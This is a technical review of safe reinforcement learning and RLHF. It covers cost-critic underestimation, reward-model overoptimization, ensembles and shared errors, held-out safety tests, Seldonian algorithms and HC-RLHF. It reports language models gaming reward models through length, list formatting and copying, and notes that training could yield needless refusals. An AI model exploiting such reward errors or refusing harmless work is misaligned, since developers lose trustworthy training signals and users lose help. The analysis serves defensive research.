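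A developer can also measure how large the adjustment should be. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, compare the critic's average estimate with the average cost observed in the latest training round and subtract the difference from every estimate. If the critic is 2 too low on average, every estimate rises by 2, which is equivalent to lowering the limit by 2. They use the adjusted estimates to find safer actions that guide training. The correction is rough, as they acknowledge, because the two averages cover different states and different amounts of remaining time.

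Underestimates and violations occur together, but that doesn't settle which causes which. In Li and colleagues' navigation tasks, both appeared early in training, and changing how the agent explored made little difference. They conclude that underestimation is the main difficulty when costs are rare. However, an untrained policy often hits obstacles, and a new network whose estimates start near zero will underestimate those costs even if nothing optimizes against it. Early underestimates may therefore reflect slow learning more than the optimizer's curse.

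Violations can also occur with a perfect critic. Liu and colleagues describe how λ falls once a policy satisfies its cost limit, so that optimizing for reward can take the policy back over the limit. CAL's augmented Lagrangian reduces these swings, so part of its advantage over SAC-Lag is probably unrelated to underestimation.

### Simulations with a known cost

Apart from the advertising test, these experiments used simulators that report the exact cost of every step. The critic therefore has to predict how costs add up without having to learn what counts as harm. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real cost signals may be noisy, and that collecting unsafe examples can be prohibitively expensive in areas such as autonomous driving.

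*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) compares agents given exact costs with agents that must also learn the cost signal. On six simulated tasks with a cost limit of 20, PPO-Lagrangian with exact costs ended with true costs between 18.5 and 20.8. PPO-BT, which learned the costs from preference comparisons, exceeded the limit on all six tasks, with true costs between 20.4 and 28.2. The paper's own preference-based method did better, with true costs between 17.8 and 20.7.

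An on-policy algorithm with exact costs can correct λ by observing what its policy does, even if the critic predicts poorly. If the costs are learned, any systematic error in the cost model would remain no matter how many episodes the algorithm observed.

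## Do several reward or harm models protect a language model's training better than one?

Several reward models usually protect training better than one, but they don't protect against errors they all share. Almost all the evidence concerns reward models rather than harm models. Dai and colleagues trained a chatbot against a harm model but used only one at a time, and the main studies of ensembles measured the quality or factual accuracy of answers.

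### Training from human feedback

Developers usually start by fine-tuning a language model on example answers. They then have it write several answers to each prompt, ask people which answer they prefer, and fit a reward model r̂ to the choices. Most assume the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which

> P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r̂(x, y₂) − r̂(x, y₁)))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73 percent of comparisons, and one that scores three points higher should win 95 percent.

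*Best-of-N selection*, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the selected answers remain fairly close to the original distribution. Their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from it is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.6 for N = 4 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Reinforcement learning instead changes the weights to raise the average of

> r̂(x, y) − τ ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

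The second term averages to the KL penalty, and τ is again its weight.

### When more optimization makes answers worse

To find out how far training can safely go, researchers need to know the true quality of many answers, and human ratings on that scale are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

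The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these curves fitted the gold score well:

> best-of-N: gold score = d (α − βd)
>
> reinforcement learning: gold score = d (α − β ln d)

The original model scores zero, and α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-N selection, the gold score peaks at d = 2, or about 150 answers per prompt, with a gain of one standard deviation of the gold scores. At d = 4, or about 24 million answers, the gold score is back to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

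Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Independent, normally distributed noise cannot explain the fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of it, and therefore the β term, to extrapolation. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

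In their reinforcement learning runs, the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score, widening the gap between the two. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Kwa and colleagues showed that heavy-tailed errors are a separate reason to doubt the penalty.

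Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of data. In their theoretical model, answers have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ. If the developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K, then

> gain in true reward ≤ σ √( 2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)) )

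where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise this ceiling. More data raises it only slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 lifts the ceiling from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

The experiment tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best gold score. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0 percent, and one proportional to M explained only 57 percent. These results show sharply diminishing returns but hardly distinguish between the first two formulas. The theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside the dataset, whereas real reward models generalize to new answers.

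### Labelling new answers and refitting the models

If extrapolation causes the decline, a developer can stop partway, label the policy's new answers, fit a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues calculated what their curve for reinforcement learning implies for k such rounds, each covering a distance of d/k:

> gold score = d (α − β ln d + β ln k)

At the distance d where a single round would peak, the gold score is βd with one round and βd(1 + ln k) with k rounds, so three rounds would give about 2.1 times the gain. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test. It also leaves the part of the error due to noise unchanged.

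Dai and colleagues applied this approach to a harm model in three rounds of Safe RLHF. In each round, they collected three to six answers per prompt from the current chatbot for labelling, refitted the reward and harm models, and trained the chatbot again. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the chatbot to find prompts that still produced harmful answers, and added them to the data.

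Comparisons alone would only rank answers, so the harm model is also trained on the safety labels, which push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. This gives the limit a fixed reference point. On test data from the same round, the harm model classified 95.6 percent of answers correctly in the first round, 84.5 percent in the second and 85.9 percent in the third. The drop suggests that the later answers were harder to judge, probably in part because of the attack prompts.

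People judged the main safety result, but not all of the others:

| Result | Judge |
|---|---|
| Harmful answers fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent | Crowdworkers |
| Harmlessness rating rose by 238 points | Human evaluators |
| Harmlessness rating rose by 268 points | GPT-4 |
| Harm scores shifted downward over the three rounds | A harm model fitted to data from all rounds |
| Better balance of helpfulness and harmlessness than with seven fixed penalties on harm | GPT-4 |

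The ratings use the Elo system from chess, so a lead of 238 points means winning about 80 percent of comparisons. The fall in harmful answers therefore does not depend on the learned model's own scores for the chatbot.

It is less clear how much of the fall came from refitting, because each round also brought new prompts and more training. To isolate the effect of refitting, Dai and colleagues would have needed to train a second chatbot for as long, on the same prompts, against the harm model from the first round. They also report the human judgments and the harm scores separately, so their main results do not show how much the harm model underestimated harm in each round.

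### Three ways to combine several models

Fresh labels cost money, so researchers have also tried to get more protection from existing labels by fitting several models and combining their scores. Suppose five harm models score two answers. Answer A gets 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1. Answer B gets 0, 3.4, 3.5, 3.5 and 3.6, so one model rates it harmless and the other four rate it more harmful than A.

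| Rule | For rewards | For harm | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average | Average | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Worst case | Lowest score | Highest score | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Variance penalty (k = 0.5) | Average − k × variance | Average + k × variance | 3.0 | 3.8 |

By the mean, B looks safer because of a single low score. Under the other two rules, A looks safer.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared these rules for rewards. Their setup was like Gao and colleagues', with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, and they trained five proxies of 44 million parameters each. Because human raters often disagree, they ran the experiment once with clean labels and once with 25 percent of the labels flipped.

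For best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 answers, all three rules beat the average single proxy, with gold scores up to about 30 percent higher with clean labels and up to about 75 percent higher with flipped ones. The worst-case rule and the variance penalty prevented overoptimization in both cases, but the mean did so only with clean labels.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single proxy, stopping it took a weight of 0.2, and the policy then performed considerably worse.

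Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five proxies disagreed during training with flipped labels. When the policy maximized the mean, the variance between the proxies grew to about 2.5 times its starting value. With the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20 percent. This fits the explanation that a policy trained on the mean learns to produce answers that one or two proxies overrate. Ensembles of four and five proxies did about equally well, and usually better than ensembles of three.

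### Errors that all the models share

Coste and colleagues' five proxies started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same labels, including the same flipped ones. They differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer and the order of the training data, and models this similar can easily make the same mistakes.

Suppose each of m models has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. Then

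> variance of the average error = σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)
>
> expected variance between the models = σ² (1 − ρ)

If the errors of five models have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.75, averaging the models reduces the standard deviation of the error by only 11 percent, and their disagreement reflects only a quarter of the error variance. Even infinitely many models would reduce the standard deviation by only 13 percent. Correlation between the models' errors thus makes an ensemble less useful, whereas correlation between the errors for different options weakens the optimizer's curse.

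Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much it matters where the differences between reward models come from. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times, which produced 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news without factual errors. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers in the first two tasks, they chose different answers more than half the time.

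A *pretrain ensemble* combines five models with different pretraining, and a *finetune ensemble* combines five that share it. For the largest reward models and best-of-N selection on Reddit summaries, the selected summary beat one from the original policy this often:

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Finetune ensemble, mean | 87.3% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 90.0% |

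A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged these comparisons, so it may share some of the ensembles' errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2, a general language model, as the judge instead, ensembles still did better than single models. But the PaLM 2 judgments also showed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made answers worse, so an evaluator trained on the same preference data can miss some of this decline.

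Taking the mean usually worked as well as any other rule, or nearly as well. Taking the lowest score was worse overall, though cautious rules had a slight advantage with smaller reward models on the Reddit task. In Coste and colleagues' experiments with flipped labels, by contrast, cautious rules were clearly better than the mean. This may be because caution helps most when individual models make large errors of their own, as small models fitted to very noisy labels do.

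Even pretrain ensembles did not stop the policy from exploiting shared errors:

- The helpful assistant put about half of its answers in list format, compared with about 8 percent of the answers in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries became twice as long, and the longest passage they copied from the post also doubled in length.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

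In each case, all five reward models favored the change. Reinforcement learning greatly amplified what was at most a slight preference in the data for longer summaries and more copying. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that models tend to disagree about borderline cases like those in the data. Far from the data, they may all extrapolate in the same direction, so disagreement remains low where the errors are large.

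Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute, and most methods that need less give up some of this variety. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles in which all members share one main network and differ only in their last layer. Other ensembles use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights for each member, and one comparison found these more effective against reward hacking. In both designs the members share their pretraining, the weakness that Eisenstein and colleagues identified. Another method averages the weights of several reward models into one model, which reduces the compute needed for scoring but leaves no disagreement to measure.

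### One formula for the three rules

Until recently, developers had little theory to help them choose between the mean, the worst case and the variance penalty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived all three from one expression. They treat an answer's reward as uncertain, with a distribution p that an ensemble might supply. An imaginary opponent may replace p with a worse distribution but pays τ for each unit of KL divergence from p. For harm, the score after the opponent's best move is

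> cautious harm = τ ln E[ exp(harm / τ) ]

where the average is over p. A small τ makes changes cheap, so the opponent can put nearly all the weight on the highest score. A large τ makes them expensive, and the result stays near the mean. For answer B above, the formula gives 2.9 with τ = 10, 3.3 with τ = 1 and 3.5 with τ = 0.1. The mean is 2.8 and the highest score is 3.6.

If the distribution is normal, the formula reduces to the average plus variance/(2τ), which is the variance penalty with k = 1/(2τ). Hahami and colleagues propose using the same τ as in the KL penalty so that the developer has one fewer setting to choose, though they note that the two values can differ.

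The normal approximation can go wrong when the ensemble's scores are lopsided. With τ = 1, it gives answer B a score of 3.8, although no member scored it above 3.6. Five models also give a poor estimate of the variance, with a typical relative error of 71 percent, and reducing that error to 20 percent would take 51 models. Even an exact estimate would help only if the models' disagreement matched their errors, which it does not when they share mistakes.

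The derivation assumes an opponent, so it does not prove that caution is right. Hahami and colleagues also give a Bayesian derivation without an opponent, in which the sign flips and uncertainty makes an answer look better, raising its reward by variance/(2τ) for a normal distribution. A developer has to choose between the two versions on other grounds, such as how bad it would be to underestimate harm. The paper is purely theoretical and offers no evidence on which rule works best in training.

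### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

If several models can make the same mistake on an unfamiliar answer, it may help to detect unfamiliarity directly. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this for best-of-N selection with a single reward model:

1. Take the reward model's internal representation of an answer, from one of its middle layers.
2. Train a second, smaller network to predict that representation, using typical answers from the language model.
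3. For each new answer, measure the prediction error and subtract a multiple of it from the reward.

The second network predicts well for answers like those it was trained on and poorly for others, so a large error suggests that the reward model is extrapolating. In Yu and colleagues' tests, however, larger versions of this network predicted the representations more accurately but led to worse selection, apparently because they also predicted unfamiliar answers well.

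Yu and colleagues used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and up to 512 answers per question. They trained the second network only on answers to school mathematics problems (GSM8K). They also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied, difficult reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table shows the percentage of correct answers at N = 512, with the best result at any N in brackets.

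| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 71.5 (79.3) | 8.5 (11.5) | 1.7 (17.3) |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1 (82.6) | 10.1 (12.3) | 11.0 (18.5) |
| Penalty only | 80.3 (81.3) | 11.9 (13.6) | 22.1 (22.9) |

The penalty greatly reduced the damage from a wide search, but on the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best. The method did well on those sets because it picked typical answers, and using the reward model only made its choices worse.

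Some of the gain may also come from formatting. Yu and colleagues say their method prefers answers in the expected format. The prompts specified a format for the final number, and typical GSM8K answers followed it. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer in the wrong format first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first.

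They expect the method to work for safety too but did not test this. Unlike a typical answer to a mathematics problem, which has a fair chance of being right, a typical answer to a dangerous request may be harmful. In Dai and colleagues' evaluation, 53 percent of the original chatbot's answers were harmful. If the second network learned from such a chatbot, it would treat harmful answers as familiar and could penalize an unusual but careful refusal.

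### Can caution make reward hacking worse?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that caution early in training can backfire later. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter language model by *direct preference optimization*, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. They tried values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38 for the coefficient that controls how close the trained model stays to the starting model. They then trained each version further to raise the average score of three reward models, while measuring its actual accuracy on GSM8K.

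Sahoo and colleagues divide the reward models' score and the actual accuracy each by its value at the start of this second stage. They measure damage by adding up, over time, how far the first ratio exceeds the second, ignoring periods when it doesn't. The damage was 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 for the three coefficients, so the most conservative version appeared to have the most damage. They suggest that conservative training makes a model's answers less varied, and that the reward models disagree more about such answers, which gives the policy more errors to exploit.

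The evidence for this is weak. Three results fall into increasing order by chance one time in six, so the ordering alone cannot support the reported p < 0.05. The gap was also negative most of the time. By the paper's definition, a negative gap means that accuracy had grown more than the reward models' score, relative to their starting values, yet the paper takes it as a sign that the reward models overestimated performance.

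The gap fell as low as minus three million for the least conservative version. That could easily happen if the first measured accuracy was zero, because the calculation then divides by a tiny constant. The damage measure ignores negative gaps, so this version's low total may be an artifact of the calculation.

The proposed explanation is also poorly supported. Entropy, a measure of how varied a model's output is, was nearly the same in all three versions, at about 0.81 to 0.82. In the most conservative version, it rose slightly in the second stage instead of falling. The proof in the paper's appendix also shows that entropy rises or stays the same as the coefficient increases, the opposite of what the main text claims. The disagreement between the reward models did rise with the coefficient, but only from 1.80 to 2.09.

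A further confounder is that the same coefficient also sets the strength of the penalty in the second stage, so the three versions differed in both stages of training. Caution before further training might still cause problems, but testing this would require more settings, repeated runs and the same second stage for every version. In any case, the result would not be evidence against the worst-case rule or the variance penalty, because the policy maximized the plain average of three reward models.

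### What carries over to harm models

Every experiment above except Safe RLHF used models of reward or factual accuracy. The evidence on using ensembles to estimate harm comes from tests like CAL's, mostly on simulated robots whose costs are known.

The nearest case in language models is Eisenstein and colleagues' test with news summaries, because factual errors are a kind of harm and the reward models learned from labels on individual examples. Ensembles improved results only slightly, and varying the reward models' pretraining made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that all the models rewarded very short summaries. A chatbot trained against several harm models could similarly learn to give vague answers or refuse harmless requests.

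One practical advantage of harm models is that safety labels on individual answers fix the scale of their scores, as in Safe RLHF, where the labels set the zero point. Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt leaves its predictions unchanged, so two reward models can agree on every comparison and still give very different scores. Taking the lowest score is then meaningless unless the developer first puts the scores on a common scale.

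The size of any added margin matters when training limits average harm. Suppose the average harm score is 0.08 and the limit is 0.10. If a variance penalty adds 0.03 on average, the score becomes 0.11, so the policy appears to exceed the limit and λ rises. This is useful if the harm model underestimates harm by about 0.03. Otherwise, the chatbot becomes less helpful for no reason. The right margin can't be determined from the experiments with reward models, because they didn't include a limit.

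Using the highest of several harm scores would also miss a blind spot that all the models share. If five harm models have all learned to react to the same trigger words, they might score a harmful answer without those words between 0.05 and 0.07. The worst-case rule would then rate the answer at 0.07, and the variance penalty would add almost nothing because the scores are so close.

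## Can a test on held-out data catch the underestimate?

A held-out test can catch the part of the underestimate that comes from picking the lowest of many noisy results, as long as the test data wasn't used to make the choice. But if the developer scores the test answers with the harm model used in training, that model's errors remain in the result. To remove them, the developer needs fresh human labels or records of what happened.

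### Choosing on one part, measuring on another

*Sample splitting* divides the data in two. The developer chooses a policy s using the first part and estimates its harm again from the second part alone. Call this second estimate ĉ₂. If it is unbiased for any fixed policy and its noise is independent of the first part, then

> E[ĉ₂(s) | first part] = c(s)

because the choice of s is already final when the second part's noise comes in. This works for any number of options and any way of choosing, and it needs no prior.

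In the earlier example of 20 policies, the lowest estimate averaged 2.4 and the selected policy's true harm averaged 3.7. If the developer splits the data equally, the noise in each half has a standard deviation of 1.41 instead of 1. The lowest first-half estimate then averages 1.8, but the selected policy's true harm and its second-half estimate both average 3.9. The second-half estimate is therefore unbiased, but it is noisier than an estimate from all the data, and the selected policy is slightly worse on average. Collecting new data for the test would avoid the worse choice.

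The economist Isaiah Andrews and co-authors correct for the selection without splitting the data, an approach called *inference on winners*. In a simple version with independent normal errors, the winning estimate follows a normal distribution cut off at the runner-up's estimate, because it had to be lower to win. The corrected estimate is the true harm for which half of the results from this distribution would fall at or below the observed one.

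Suppose the winner's estimate is 2.4 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the runner-up's estimate is 5, the corrected estimate for the winner is still 2.4, with a 95 percent upper bound of 4.1. If the runner-up's estimate is 3, the corrected estimate is 3.2 and the upper bound is 7.5. When the two estimates are close, the data provide little information about how harmful the winner is.

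Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, point out that such corrections fix only the evaluation. If the search picked a bad policy, correcting the estimate doesn't improve the policy.

### Testing until something passes

A held-out test no longer protects against the underestimate once its results influence which policy the developer chooses. If a developer scores 20 equally harmful policies on the same held-out data and reports the lowest score, that score is on average 1.87 standard deviations too low, just as it would be if the developer had held nothing out. Retraining a policy on the prompts it failed and then testing it on them again can be even more misleading, because the new policy may have learned to handle only those prompts.

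Using new test data for every attempt does not fully solve the problem. Suppose each training run produces a policy from the same population as before, with an average harm of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The test noise also has a standard deviation of 1. If the developer releases a policy only when its estimated harm plus 1.28 is at most the limit of 4, a policy whose true harm is exactly 4 has a 10 percent chance of passing.

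In a single attempt, the chance of releasing a policy that exceeds the limit is only about 1.5 percent, largely because just 5 percent of policies pass. If the developer keeps retraining until one passes, which takes about 19 attempts on average, that chance rises to 28 percent. A published safety result is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also states how many versions it tested and whether earlier results led to changes.

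A developer who decides in advance how many tests to run can divide the permitted chance of error among them, as the Bonferroni correction does for pessimistic bounds.

### The Seldonian procedure

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues built a held-out test into the learning algorithm in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). They call such algorithms *Seldonian*, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behavior, which is above zero when the behavior is unacceptable, and a permitted probability δ. An algorithm a that learns from data D must satisfy

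> Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability refers to the random data. If many developers ran the algorithm, each on their own dataset, no more than a share δ of them should end up with an unacceptable policy. The general procedure has four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to find a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's g.
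4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most zero, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

For m test results, the bound based on Student's t-test is

> upper bound = average + t × standard deviation / √m

where t is about 1.28 if δ is 0.1 and m is large. In the second step, Thomas and colleagues double this margin when they predict whether a candidate will pass, so that fewer candidates narrowly fail. A poor prediction makes the algorithm return nothing more often, but it cannot break the guarantee, which depends only on the test. Their regression algorithm uses 20 percent of the data to find the candidate and 80 percent to test it.

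Returning nothing is safe only if the developer has an acceptable alternative, such as keeping the current system. The option to return nothing matters because some limits are impossible to meet, and sometimes there is too little data to show that a policy meets them.

The t-test assumes that the average of the results is normally distributed, which is usually only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues therefore call algorithms that rely on it *quasi-Seldonian*. Hoeffding's inequality does not need this assumption if harm has a known range, but it requires a wider margin. For 4,000 results between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the margin at δ = 0.1 is 0.017 with Hoeffding's inequality and 0.002 with the t-test.

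In one experiment, researchers predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Two quasi-Seldonian algorithms kept the difference between the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points, with a guarantee of approximately 95 percent. In a related task, the researchers tested five definitions of fairness over 250 trials, and only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably met all five. The safety test compared predictions with the students' actual grades in the first task and for three of the five definitions in the second. The other two definitions compare only how often the algorithm predicts high grades for men and for women.

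The guarantee covers one run of the algorithm. After k runs, the chance of having returned at least one unacceptable solution can be as high as kδ, so with δ = 0.1 there is no guarantee after ten runs. Thomas and colleagues list safe reuse of the test data as an open question. They also state that the framework does not address undesirable behavior the user never considered.

### Applying the procedure to a chatbot

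Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added this procedure to Safe RLHF and called the result HC-RLHF. During training, the chatbot has to keep an inflated harm score below the limit:

> average harm score + K × standard deviation ≤ d
>
> K = 4t/√B + 2t/√n

Here B is the number of answers in a training batch and n is the number of prompts set aside for the safety test. The inflation is meant to offset the effect of reusing the same training prompts, which can make a candidate look more likely to pass than it is. After training, the chatbot answers the n new prompts, the harm model scores the answers, and the developer releases the chatbot only if the t-test bound on its average score is within the limit.

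With δ = 0.1, 4,000 test prompts and a batch of 128 answers, K is about 0.5. Training therefore aims for an average score half a standard deviation below the limit, while the test requires a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations. A chatbot that meets the training constraint should pass easily.

Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, a limit of 0 and δ = 0.1. They checked each result on a large held-out dataset and found no failures. If the true failure rate were 10 percent, 30 independent trials would produce no failures only 4 percent of the time, so the result barely supports the guarantee. The trials resampled the same data, so they are less informative than independent ones. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test rejects unsafe chatbots.

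They then compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five limits, using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters:

| Limit on average harm score | Safe RLHF | HC-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Met | Met |
| −4 | Met | Met |
| −7 | Met | Met |
| −9 | Exceeded | Met |
| −12 | Exceeded | Met |

Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran a single trial at each limit. HC-RLHF also trained toward a stricter target, so its advantage may come entirely from the extra margin. Safe RLHF might have done equally well with a lower limit.

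### Scoring the test with the same harm model

HC-RLHF defines harm as the score that its learned harm model gives. The safety test uses new prompts but the same harm model, so it accounts only for the possibility that the average score on the test prompts differs from the average on all prompts. It does not account for harm that the labels omit, systematic errors in the harm model, or noise from the model's training labels.

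In the earlier example of 100 possible answers, every answer has a true harm of 0.3, but the harm model gives ten of them a score of 0.1. A policy that draws 60 percent of its answers from those ten and the rest from correctly scored answers has an average score of 0.18. With 4,000 new prompts, the upper bound at δ = 0.1 is about 0.182, so the policy meets a limit of 0.2 even though its true harm is 0.3. Testing on a million prompts would estimate the average score more precisely but would not correct the harm model's error.

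Another problem is that the limits of −9 and −12 in HC-RLHF have no fixed meaning in terms of actual harm. Chittepu and colleagues trained their harm model only on comparisons between answers, without the safety labels that fix the zero point in Safe RLHF, so nothing in this training makes zero the boundary between safe and harmful.

Chittepu and colleagues also used a different judge, GPT-4o mini, to compare the harmlessness of HC-RLHF's and Safe RLHF's answers to 100 new prompts. With the Llama model, HC-RLHF won 46 comparisons and lost 29. With a Qwen model of the same size, it won 49 and lost 33. These results suggest some real improvement over Safe RLHF, but they cannot show whether either chatbot met its limit.

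The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues note that harmful prompts that were rare in training may become more common, or that users may rephrase them to avoid detection. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, a later paper by two of the same researchers and others, also treats the harm model as fixed. It warns that its setting for the multiplier λ may be sensitive to differences between the prompts used to choose it and users' prompts.

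### Fresh human labels

The developer can find the harm model's own errors by asking people to label the chosen policy's answers. Suppose the harm of 0.3 in the example means that people would judge 30 percent of those answers harmful. Of 400 newly labelled answers, they would mark about 120 as harmful, give or take nine. That is far above the 80 that a limit of 0.2 allows, so the labels would reveal the error, which even a million scores from the harm model would not do.

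A second harm model is a weaker substitute. Fitting it to new labels makes its noise independent of the first model's, but both models may make the same mistakes on unfamiliar answers, as the reward models in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments did.

If raters follow the same instructions as before, their labels will omit the same harms. Detecting rare harms also takes many labels. If none of 400 answers is harmful, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of harm is 0.75 percent. Showing that a disaster occurs less than once in a million answers would take about three million labelled answers without one.

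### Reusing recorded outcomes

Sometimes the developer has records of what happened under an older policy, such as patients' health after treatment. *Inverse propensity weighting* uses them to estimate the harm of a new policy without deploying it. Each recorded case gets the weight

> W = (probability of the recorded action under the new policy) / (probability under the old policy)

and the new policy's estimated harm is the average of W × recorded harm. Cases that the new policy would produce more often count for more.

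Suppose an old policy randomly assigned treatment A to 900 patients and treatment B to 100. Treatment A harmed 18 patients and B harmed one. A new policy would assign each treatment half the time, so each A case gets a weight of 0.56 and each B case a weight of 5. The new policy's estimated rate of harm is (18 × 0.56 + 1 × 5)/1,000, or 1.5 percent, compared with 1.9 percent under the old policy. If B had harmed one more patient, both rates would be 2.0 percent.

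Large weights make the estimate noisy. By a common measure, the effective sample size of the 1,000 records is about 900 for evaluating a policy that chooses B 20 percent of the time, 360 for one that chooses it half the time, and 100 for one that always chooses it.

The method is unbiased only if the old policy gave a nonzero probability to every action the new one might take, and the developer knows those probabilities. One person's treatment must also not affect another's outcome. Finally, no unrecorded factor may have influenced both the action and the outcome, a condition that random assignment satisfies.

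*Doubly robust* estimation combines the records with a learned model that predicts outcomes such as harm. It starts from the model's predictions and adds the weighted average of the model's errors on the recorded cases. Accurate predictions reduce the noise in the estimate, and inaccurate ones do not bias it if the weights are correct.

Using recorded outcomes does not by itself prevent the optimizer's curse. In a simulation of insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, Thomas and colleagues used this kind of weighting to estimate the value of many policies from the same records. An ordinary algorithm that picked the policy with the best estimate often made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalized it. Their quasi-Seldonian algorithm changed the dosing only when the data gave enough confidence that low blood sugar would not increase. In 200 trials, it never made low blood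 sugar more common, and it found improvements with one to five months of data.

Chatbots are harder to evaluate this way. The weight for an answer is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model generates one at a time. If a new policy makes each of an answer's 200 tokens 5 percent more likely, the answer's weight is about 17,000. A few such answers could determine the estimate. If a chatbot has changed much, it is usually more practical to collect and label new answers.

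### Why the easiest policy to test stays near the old one

A policy that is better on average can still fail its test, because large changes produce noisy estimates. Bastani and colleagues take the test into account when they choose the policy, an approach they call *inference-aware policy optimization*. They consider both the expected improvement over the old policy and the expected *z-score*, which is the estimated improvement divided by its standard error. A higher z-score makes a held-out test more likely to confirm the improvement.

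Take a choice between two actions. For each case i, let b(i) be the benefit of switching from one action to the other, and v(i) the variance of the weighted estimate of that benefit. If the new policy changes the probability of the second action by a(i), then

> improvement = average of a(i) × b(i)
>
> standard error = √( sum of a(i)² × v(i) ) / number of cases

Doubling every change doubles both the improvement and the standard error, so the z-score stays the same. The z-score is highest when the changes are proportional to b(i)/v(i), so that the largest changes are made where the benefit is large and well measured. The developer can scale up all the changes together until some case reaches a probability of 0 or 1. After that, only the other cases can change further, so the expected improvement keeps rising but the z-score falls.

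In one of their examples, two cases would benefit equally from the second action, but the outcomes are much noisier in one, with a standard deviation of 1 rather than 0.1. The old policy chose each action half the time. The most testable policy always chooses the second action in the precise case, but only 50.5 percent of the time in the noisy one. It has an expected z-score of 10 and achieves about half of the possible improvement. Always choosing the second action in both cases achieves all of the improvement, but with an expected z-score of 2.

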